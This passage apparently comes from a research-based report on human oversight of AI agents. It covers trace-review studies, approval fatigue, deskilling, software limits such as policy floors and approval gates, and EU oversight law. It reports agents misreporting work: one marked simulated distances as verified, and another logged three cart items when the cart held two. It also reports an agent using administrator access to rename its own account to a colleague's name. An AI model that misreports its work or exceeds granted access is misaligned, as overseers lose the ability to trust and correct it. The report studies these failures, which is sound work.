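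4. It confirms that there was frost on the night of 14 January.
5. It compares the plumber's invoice with a price list and accepts €3,600.
6. It subtracts the €400 excess, which leaves €3,200.
7. It repeats the calculation and confirms that €3,200 is below the policy's limit.
8. It recommends a payment of €3,200 and quotes the clause on the excess.

The correct payment is €2,600. Every step after the second is reasonable given what came before, and the check at step 7 relies on the same wrong policy, so it finds no error. If the handler opens the quoted document, she will find the clause word for word. She will notice the mistake only if she compares the policy's dates with the date of the burst. Both are in the trace, but the final report gives her no reason to compare them.

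Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, the trace contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed. In 60 of those, an agent had received this evidence and did not act on it. One agent, whose job was to verify results, noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually retried or made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

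Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions. A supervisor who investigated every contradiction might spend much of her time on false alarms.

An agent can also reach a correct result by a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society (Passi and Singh, 2026), describes an agent that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer was close enough to pass. With other flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer. The researchers found it only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

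### What people notice in a trace

Reading the whole trace is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. A summary is quicker to read but may leave out the step that went wrong.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to present a trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI. Its agent operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft.

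In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. Among the attempts they completed, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of 10 lists of a website's tuna appetisers and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

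The second study tested three shorter displays on finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a brief explanation with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
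| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. For example, a flowchart of the burst-pipe claim would have included "find policy", which is a correct step.

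For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers with each display.

| Result | Ordinary trace | Trace with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
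| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the published percentages and averages. By these counts, participants caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary trace. The slight gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. Participants rejected wrong answers faster with the new display, though this could be due to chance. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, and their average confidence in these was higher than in the wrong answers they rejected (4.2). With so few participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

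The checklist's design probably contributed. The researchers wrote it by hand and based it on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. In the insurance example, "policy covers the damage" would have had a tick. A list of assumptions could have helped the handler if it had included "used last year's policy", but an agent is unlikely to list an assumption it hasn't identified. One participant pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

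### Tests that cannot reveal the defect

More checking does not necessarily help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising an agent that wrote code. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. They also sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

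For example, suppose an agent writes a program that applies a customer discount, but applies it twice to anyone with two accounts. The supervisor tests it on ten customers, each with one account, and all ten prices are correct. Repeating the test won't reveal the defect, because a correct program would give these customers the same prices. The security analysts' tunnel alerts were uninformative for the same reason. To find the defect, the supervisor first has to think of a customer for whom the correct and defective programs would give different prices.

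*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes between how well people think they are supervising, what they do, and whether their supervision works. An organisation can measure how well people think they are doing with a questionnaire and what they do with an activity log, but in this study both would have been misleading about whether the supervision worked.

### How much autonomy people choose

People can also supervise an agent while it works. *HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of autonomy in an agent that turns scientific data into images. Three visualisation experts, four scientists and five novices each tried all three levels, on different tasks. At the highest level, the agent worked with minimal intervention. At the middle level, participants could guide it. At the lowest, the agent also asked for feedback and reused what it had learned.

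Tasks took an average of 9.8 minutes at the highest level of autonomy, 11.7 at the middle level and 13.5 at the lowest, though these differences could be due to chance. When the participants then chose a level for a final task, seven chose the highest, two the middle and three the lowest. Five of the seven trained participants chose the highest level, compared with two of the five novices, but these groups are far too small to show that expertise makes people delegate more.

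The experiment cannot show which level is safest. Everyone finished the study, and participants answered an average of 11.75 out of 12 questions about the images correctly, so no level could do much better than another. Ai and colleagues write that involving people more improved task completion, but these results don't show that. The experiment measured how long supervision takes, not how many of the agent's errors it catches.

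Professional developers also seem to do little supervision while an agent works. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who used coding agents described setting limits before they wrote any instructions and agreeing on a plan before the agent started. Passi and Singh call such preparation steering. For instance, the insurer could let the agent open only the policy in force on the date of the damage, which would have prevented the mistake at step two. However, steering requires someone to anticipate the mistake.

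### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they take a consequential action. Approval fatigue sets in when a person has approved so many requests that she stops paying close attention. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests each working day and one in 500 would cause harm. Someone who approves them all without reading is right 99.8% of the time and makes about one mistake a week. If the harm appears later or affects someone else, she won't learn from her daily work that she should have read the requests.

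*Silent Reliance or Diligent Review* covers 212,297 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that 12 AI agents submitted to real software projects on the website GitHub. Developers accepted 73.9% of them without modification and took a median of about 12 minutes to triage one. The study interprets this as a sign of "silent reliance". It could be, but 12 minutes may be enough for a small change and, as with the security analysts' unedited drafts, the record doesn't show how closely anyone read the work.

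Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving every step and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of attention. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

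Fewer requests would reduce fatigue, but each must come at a useful time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a conceptual paper, points out that approval is not meaningful control if the person receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the important change. A request to approve the €3,200 payment comes in time, but it won't help much if the only evidence attached is last year's policy.

### Whether supervision erodes the supervisor's skill

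Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents tires reviewers and also erodes their skill at judging the work. Rest relieves the tiredness but does not restore the skill. Their argument builds on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants. Automation leaves operators to handle the unusual situations that it cannot manage. But operators keep their skills by running the plant, so those who mostly watch become less able to take over. They also know less about the plant's current state when an alarm sounds. As automation improves, operators get even less practice before a difficult emergency.

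Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. A person who delegates a task gets less practice looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, and a beginner may never learn how. Meanwhile, the agent produces more than the person can read, so she relies on quick signs of quality, such as fluent writing or a sensible plan. Her approvals may then be used to train or evaluate the agent. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could make agents produce more of them, which would weaken review further.

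This position paper has no new data, and the feedback loop through training is a hypothesis. Some of the evidence it cites is also too weak to support its conclusion. For example, in one cited study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. The researchers measured this during the writing, so it suggests that participants did less mental work, not that they had become worse writers.

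*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence. It covers four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the live video, and compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

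The study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the software because they had grown used to its help. That would be just as bad for patients but probably easier to reverse.

It is unclear how far the result applies to language-model agents. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual skill, and the knowledge needed to judge an insurance claim may fade more slowly. But the colonoscopy software only marks the image, and the doctor still does the whole examination. An agent that finds and reads the documents takes away much more of the expert's practice. Loss of skill is therefore a serious possibility for people who supervise agents, but the study does not estimate how large or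 how fast it would be. An organisation could measure any loss by having its experts handle a random sample of cases without the agent, before introducing it and every few months afterwards.

### Remedies, tested and untested

Mitchell and colleagues list about 20 remedies for developers and employers but did not test any of them on people supervising agents. The evidence from other settings is uneven.

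| Remedy | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert records her own view first | Prevent anchoring | Tested: less over-reliance in a 2021 experiment, no clear benefit in Everett and colleagues' trial |
| Compulsory pause before a risky action | Give her time to look | Indirect: Penda's compulsory pop-ups changed little until managers coached staff and repaired the tool |
| Expert states what her approval rests on | Make her examine the evidence | Untested with agents |
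| Breaks and rotation between tasks | Limit fatigue | Untested with agents |
| Regular practice without the agent | Preserve skill | Untested with agents, though the colonoscopy result makes it plausible |
| Errors planted in the agent's output | Measure how many she catches | Works as a measurement in experiments, but untested as a way to keep supervisors alert |

Requiring experts to explain only their rejections could backfire, since the extra work in Beck and colleagues' experiment discouraged justified objections too. An expert who must explain rejections should probably also have to explain approvals in high-stakes cases.

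Planted errors are the most useful of the untested remedies because they show what share of errors a reviewer catches, which organisations usually don't know. Suppose a handler reviews 200 recommendations a week and the insurer plants four errors among them. If she catches 39 of the 52 errors planted over 13 weeks, her measured catch rate is 75%, and the true rate is probably between about 62% and 85%. The insurer has to remove any planted error she misses before it reaches a customer. It also has to plant errors that the rest of the trace appears to support, such as the use of last year's policy, because a misspelt name would be easy to catch.

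Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer can use the results of this kind of monitoring to rank or punish staff, who may then concentrate on finding the planted errors. Experts would have less reason to resist the monitoring if a low score led to a break or training. The paper also proposes separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval, which follows Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions.

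Passi and Singh direct their recommendations more at organisations than at individual users. They want the builders of agents to help people connect a result to the work behind it, provide practical controls before a run starts, and show information that suits the task and the user. They want organisations that deploy agents to arrange access to records and independent review after an incident, assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise, and keep supervising an agent's work as it passes from one person into wider use. They warn that otherwise the user is mainly there to take the blame. These proposals rest on fieldwork in one laboratory and on earlier research. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so neither work independently supports the other.

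A researcher in that laboratory found a simple way to check an agent that had to classify when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If the two lines had risen and fallen together, he would have known immediately that something was wrong. But the lines would still look right if the agent attached every label to the neighbouring video frame. An equally simple check for the insurer would be to display the policy's dates beside the date of the damage.

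### Whether better agents need fewer checks

Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is different from adapting to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Improving the agents may not solve the problem either. According to Passi and Singh, a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

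Results can improve even when an agent becomes harder to supervise. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and its reviewer becomes so inattentive that she catches only 20% of its errors instead of 60%. The share of cases in which an error gets through still falls from 2% to 0.4%. If she also occasionally replaces correct recommendations with wrong ones, reviewing every case may now do more harm than good. To that extent, an organisation that insists on the same checks for a much better agent is wasting its experts' time.

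But organisations rarely keep the workload the same. If the insurer then gives the improved agent 10,000 claims instead of 1,000, the errors that get through rise from 20 to 40. If it also lets the agent handle larger claims, each error may cost more. An improved agent justifies fewer routine approvals, but the insurer should use some of the time saved to test handlers with planted errors and to have them settle some claims without the agent. Real errors will be so rare that a handler could go months without catching one, and her ordinary work would not show whether she could still spot one.

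## Limits enforced in software: recommender operations and compliance routing

People who supervise an agent lose concentration, so organisations also write limits into the software around it. Such a limit works the same way on the two-hundredth case as on the first. At the university security centre, for example, the model had read-only tools, so it could not close a ticket whatever it concluded. But many business agents have to make changes, so their designers must decide which choices to leave to the model, which ones a rule can settle, and which cases a person should see.

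### A model that chooses only at fixed points

A recommender selects the products or offers that a user of an online service sees. Engineers keep it up to date by repeatedly collecting records of what users clicked, training a new model on them and testing it against the old one. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent that helps with this work at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Staff give it instructions by chat message. During 78 days in production across three lines of business, two developer accounts used its tools 1,624 times.

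Under the design rule "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines", engineers fix the sequence of steps in advance, and the model chooses only at certain points, from a small set of options. The model first assigns each incoming message to one of six types: train a new model, retry a failed job, explain a result, work out what caused a test result, run a named procedure, or "unknown". It also fills in a short form with details such as the date and the line of business. Software checks the form before anything runs, and a missing date or an out-of-range setting stops the request. The model's later choices are just as narrow, such as which data table to refresh.

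If a training job fails, the model reads extracts from the error logs, writes a diagnosis and proposes new settings. The software posts both on a message card in the company's chat application, along with the number of earlier attempts. It then waits for an operator, who can approve the proposal, reject it and end the run, or upload her own settings. If the model's stated confidence is below 0.4, the software disables the approve button and she has to supply the settings herself. The button stays enabled for a wrong diagnosis if the stated confidence is 0.4 or higher.

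The system records the diagnosis and the model's proposal before the operator decides, so the company can later compare the proposal with what she approved. But the card doesn't show how carefully she read it.

Ao and colleagues describe some of their other safeguards, including an engineer's review of sensitive code, as team conventions rather than hard gates, so they depend on people following them even on a platform built around fixed limits.

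### Why the operator stayed

Ao and colleagues kept the operator because of two kinds of failure. Some of the model's diagnoses made sense on their own terms but broke business rules the agent had no access to. Operators also made decisions for reasons nobody had written down, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze.

Suppose a training job runs out of memory and the model proposes to rerun it tonight with more memory. The logs support the proposal, but the operator heard in a meeting that a regulator wants no changes to this product's rankings until the end of the month. A better model would make the same proposal, because that fact isn't in any system it can read. The security analysts who knew about student tunnels had the same kind of advantage over their agent.

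Missing business rules are easier to handle, because an engineer can add one once somebody notices the gap. The Tencent team already extracts about 400 known pitfalls from its engineers' documentation and supplies them to the model. Unwritten reasons are harder to handle because they keep changing, but a person who has to approve the proposal can apply them without first writing them as rules.

Ao and colleagues also rejected consulting the operator only when the model is unsure, because every repair changes computing systems that other teams share, and the company wants to be able to trace a later incident to a particular approval. This is an argument about accountability. It doesn't show that the operator's review improves the decisions, since approvals would be just as traceable if she approved every card unread.

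The evidence on human review is minimal. It comes from an 8-day pilot in March 2026, with 16 runs and two test accounts. Nine runs finished successfully. Four ended at a stage where a failed training job produces a card for a person to answer, and in one of those the tester never answered it. The pilot was too small to produce an approval rate. One impression from the pilot, reported only as a hypothesis, is that campaign managers treat the model's proposal as authoritative while engineers edit it. If this is true, the people most likely to know about an upcoming campaign are also the least likely to challenge the model's diagnosis.

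In the second line of business, staff adjust the weights that help determine which items customers see, and they made about 920 changes in 30 days. The agent calculates the likely effect of a change, and staff decide whether to make it. The agent also compared the weights staff had set with those in use in production. For one item, the weight in use was 67 times lower because a separate system was limiting it. Staff therefore had less control than they thought. Changing the weight had much less effect than they expected, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Displaying the two weights side by side gave staff a reason to get the other system fixed.

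### A minimum level that the model cannot lower

Compliance routing means deciding which checks a case must pass before it can proceed. In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) tested a way to limit a model that makes this decision for new recruits at a contact-centre company. Some recruits need access to sensitive data, which company policy requires a person to approve. The experiment used 166 invented profiles that the company had supplied and judged realistic, and no human approver took part.

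The design, which they call Governed APA, has four parts.

1. Software checks that the recruit's record is complete and that every field has a permitted value.
2. The model chooses one of three levels, "standard", "enhanced" or "human approval required", and gives a reason and a confidence score. It has no other options.
3. A separate program works out the minimum level from company policy. If the model has chosen a lower one, the program raises it.
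4. If the model's answer is unusable, the program applies a level derived from the policy.

For any usable answer, the level that takes effect is therefore

level = max(model's choice, policy minimum).

Under the policy minimum, which Pacella and colleagues call a floor, a recruit with high data access who is also a manager or a contractor needs human approval. High access or contractor status alone requires at least "enhanced". In their worked example, the model proposes "enhanced" for a contractor who will be a supervisor with high access. The program raises this to human approval, and the sensitive parts of the account setup wait until a person signs off.

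| Arrangement | Sensitive cases sent for approval (of 43) | Other cases sent unnecessarily (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor | 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with the floor | 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 classed all 43 sensitive cases as "enhanced", an elevated risk level but still one level too low. It scored 74% for accuracy on whether a case needed approval, because the other 123 cases didn't. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that the model had missed every case that needed approval.

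The same policy defined both the floor and the right answers, so the result with the floor had to be perfect. As Pacella and colleagues acknowledge, it is not evidence of good judgement. The instructions left out the policy, and the models had no way to infer that this company wants a person to approve contractors with high access. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would fail to apply the rule if it were in the instructions, and it gives little support to the conclusion that instructions are not enough. Both models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters. A leading model given the rule would probably apply it nearly every time, but a few lines of code apply it every time and need very little computing power.

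The rule depends on only three fields, so an ordinary program could have made this decision without a model. In one run, the floor raised 143 of Qwen2.5's 166 choices, so the model had very little influence. Pacella and colleagues accept this and argue that the design is meant for decisions where policy leaves some discretion. That is reasonable, but their scoring counts any approval request beyond what the policy requires as a mistake, so it could not show whether the model's extra caution was ever useful.

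The floor also depends on the record being accurate. Validation catches missing and impossible values but not false ones, so if somebody enters a contractor's data access as "medium" when it is high, the record passes and the floor drops to "enhanced".

A floor also doesn't affect what the approver does with the case. With Llama 3.1, she would receive 51 of the 166 profiles, and nobody has tested how carefully she would read them. This gap is common in such designs. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) tested a research prototype for credit decisions that directed 43 of 45 requests to the right component. The prototype leaves the final decision to a human reviewer, but none of the study's research questions is about how well a reviewer decides.

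### Choosing 200 cases out of 1,000

A rule can select cases for review only if someone can say in advance what makes a case risky. Otherwise the organisation needs another signal, such as the agent's confidence or a second model's opinion. The quality of that signal can matter as much as the number of reviews.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its supervisors have time to review 200 and correct 70% of the errors they see. The number of errors left is

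100 − 0.7 × (errors among the reviewed cases).

| How the 200 cases are chosen | Errors among them | Corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a useful signal | 60 | 42 | 58 |
| At random | 20 | 14 | 86 |

To get down to 58 errors with random selection, the supervisors would have to review 600 cases, so the signal saves them 400 reviews.

The signal leaves 40 errors among the 800 cases that nobody opens. Like some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, the supervisors could add a random sample of those cases. If they used 20 of their 200 reviews for it, and the other 180 contained errors at the same rate as before, about 61 errors would be left instead of 58. Three extra errors seem acceptable in return for some information about the unopened cases, though the supervisors would need samples from several batches to learn much.

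*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used a second model's opinions to sort the labels in two datasets into groups for people to review and correct. Accuracy rose fastest per label reviewed when people started with the groups most likely to contain errors.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review different agents need to reach the same standard. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 medical audit cases. In each case, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If the agent's confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a clinician.

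The researchers chose each system's threshold on one set of cases and then tested it, unchanged, on another. A system qualified only if the results on the second set statistically supported the claim that the agent and reviewer together would be right at least 76% of the time.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases needing review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

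A hospital would need about 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits with GPT-5.4 than with the other model, even though the two look equally accurate. The target is also low for medical work, since nearly a quarter of the audits could still be wrong.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed how often reviewers would be right instead of measuring it, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If reviewers get 80% of their cases right, the required shares of review for the two systems are 68.8% and 41.6%. If they are always right, the shares fall to 27.2% and 25.6%, and the difference nearly disappears.

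Rearranging the paper's formula for overall reliability shows why. Let *a* be the agent's accuracy alone, *e* the share of cases reviewed, *h* the reviewers' accuracy, and *b* the agent's own accuracy on the cases they review. Then

reliability = *a* + *e*(*h* − *b*).

Each review adds the difference between the reviewer's accuracy and the agent's on the same kind of case. Suppose an agent is right 72.5% of the time and needs another 3.5 points. If cases are selected at random, reviewers who are right 80% of the time add 7.5 points per case reviewed, so they must review 47% of cases. If the signal selects cases on which the agent is right only half the time, each review adds 30 points and reviewing 12% is enough. With perfect reviewers, the shares are 13% and 7%. These invented examples leave out the margin for statistical uncertainty, so the shares are lower than in the experiment. A good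 signal therefore helps most when reviewers are fallible, as they are in nearly all organisations.

Cases that confuse an agent may also be hard for people, in which case reviewer accuracy (*h*) falls on the cases where the organisation relies on it. The READY method can give the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a system still qualifies. An organisation should compare that figure with its reviewers' measured accuracy before relying on the threshold.

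### Autonomy earned through a record

Limits can also be relaxed as an agent shows that it is reliable. Utah's agreement with Doctronic reduces review after a set number of cases. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an agent gain or lose autonomy separately for each skill. An insurer's agent might then settle small storm claims by itself while a handler still approves its decisions on burst pipes.

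For each skill, the agent starts by observing. It then produces drafts, and a person reviews every one. At the next level it prepares work for use, but a person approves each item before it has any outside effect. At the highest level it acts alone under monitoring. The agent can move up from the drafting level or a later one only if a person authorises the move and its correction rate (the share of outputs that people correct) is both below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. The software moves the agent back down automatically if the correction rate rises too far or the incoming cases look unfamiliar. Taken literally, the requirement that the rate fall would hold back an agent that had never needed a correction.

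The bigger difficulty is that the correction rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Suppose the agent's error rate stays at 10%. An attentive reviewer who corrects 70% of the errors produces a correction rate of 7%. If her attention fades and she corrects only 20%, the rate falls to 2%. If the agent qualifies for more autonomy below 3%, it now does so although it has not improved, and the manager who authorises the change sees the same misleading figure. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend testing reviewers with planted errors.

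Automatic demotion has a similar weakness. Once the agent acts alone, people step in only for exceptions and make few corrections, so the correction rate can stay low while quality declines. Automatic scoring may detect the decline, but ongoing human review of randomly sampled cases would be a safer basis for demotion.

The proposal has little evidence to support it so far. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, ran a small experiment with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and used another language model to score the answers. The experiment tested ways to improve answer quality, but no agent gained or lost autonomy in it, so the proposal's central idea remains untested.

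### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed limits is that people can only write rules for situations they have imagined, while a capable model might detect a danger that no rule mentions. The strength of this objection depends on whether the rules list the actions an agent is allowed to take or the ones it is forbidden to take.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. A list of permitted actions that covered only sending messages, copying the code and starting the server would have ruled out the renaming, even though hardly anyone would think to forbid it.

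A list of permitted actions doesn't help when the agent does a permitted thing for a wrong reason, such as sending a question to the wrong colleague. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong, yet no response removed the error. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the fault often lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

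New kinds of case cause a different problem. Suppose the contact-centre company starts hiring supervisors through an agency, but the form has no entry for agency staff. A record marked "agency" then fails validation and never reaches the model, which is safe as long as the record goes to a person. But a busy clerk may enter "employee" to get the form accepted. If the new supervisor's seniority is also recorded below manager level, the floor falls to "enhanced" and nobody has to approve the access, so the limit fails even though the model made no error. Testing the system on past cases, as the READY method does, would not reveal the problem, because those cases contain no agency staff.

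A floor still allows the kind of judgement raised in the objection, because the model can always add caution beyond what the rules require. In the experiment with Llama 3.1, this freedom led to eight unnecessary approvals among 166 profiles, which many companies could accept. Letting a model reduce caution is much riskier, because a mistaken agent would produce a plausible argument for skipping a check. If the rules are too strict for some new kind of case, the person responsible for the policy can change them after looking at a few examples. Until then, those cases will go through some extra approvals.

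## What the law requires of a human overseer

Companies choose most of the limits they build into their software, but legal rules on human oversight also apply to some decisions. These rules differ in whom they bind and in whether a company must show that its overseers catch mistakes or only that it has overseers.

Suppose Jana Novak asks a bank for a loan of €12,000. The bank's agent reads her payslips and bank statements, obtains a score from a credit agency and searches for earlier debts. It recommends refusal because of missed payments on a car loan, which in fact belongs to another Jana Novak. A loan officer sees the recommendation and the evidence, and decides. (For the American rule, which covers medical software, the agent will recommend a blood thinner to a physician instead.)

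### The EU AI Act: what the provider and the bank must do

The European Union's AI Act treats software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, in this case the bank, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things an overseer must be able to do.

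| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the agent matches debts to people by name |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept refusals too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what default rate "high risk" stands for |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can grant the loan despite the recommendation |
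| Intervene in the system or stop it | She can halt the agent if it keeps confusing customers |

Most of this list corresponds to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of causal power and epistemic access. The provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article's strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and not to loans. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border authorities.

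The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that responsibility for reducing the bias falls unevenly on providers and deployers. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of it, but the bank controls how many files the loan officer handles in a day, and the bank's own duties do not mention automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent the bias, since the Pakistani physicians who accepted planted errors had just completed 20 hours of training on language models.

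The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell Jana that it is using such a system to help decide on her application. If the bank has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

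Neither article mentions how much time the officer should have for each file, although "support" could reasonably include time. Neither addresses her incentives, such as a bonus for closing files quickly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume it is enough. A chart can show that the officer has authority over the file, but not that she could have discovered whose car loan it was.

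Breaches of these duties under the Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

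The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains Article 14 in detail. Guidance like this can help a provider prepare but can't change what the Act requires. Harmonised European standards will carry more legal weight, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

### GDPR and SCHUFA: when a recommendation is already the decision

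The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to Jana's case. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a bank to avoid the article by having an officer approve each refusal.

The case began when a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and said the details were a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

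The CJEU held in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's account of the facts, in which a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not have used her right to an explanation of automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

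The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if Jana does not object. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

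In Jana's case, the credit agency's score could count as a decision, for the same reason as in SCHUFA. It is less certain that the agent's recommendation would count, because the judgment concerned a number that one company passed to another. But if the officer's approval is only a formality, the bank's own refusal probably rests solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, for approval to be more than a formality, the person giving it must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

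As with the security analysts' unedited drafts, a high rate of agreement with the agent doesn't show how carefully officers read the file. A court would also need to know how long they spent, which documents they opened and what happened when they disagreed with the agent. A bank that looked only at this rate might encourage its officers to overturn a few good recommendations to look independent.

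The right to contest the refusal may protect Jana better than the officer does. If the bank tells her it refused her because of a car loan, she will know that the loan isn't hers, while the officer sees a document with the right name on it. But applicants can correct mistakes about themselves only if they learn the reasons for a refusal, and they are less likely to notice that the agent has misunderstood a lending rule.

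### The United States: software that a physician can check

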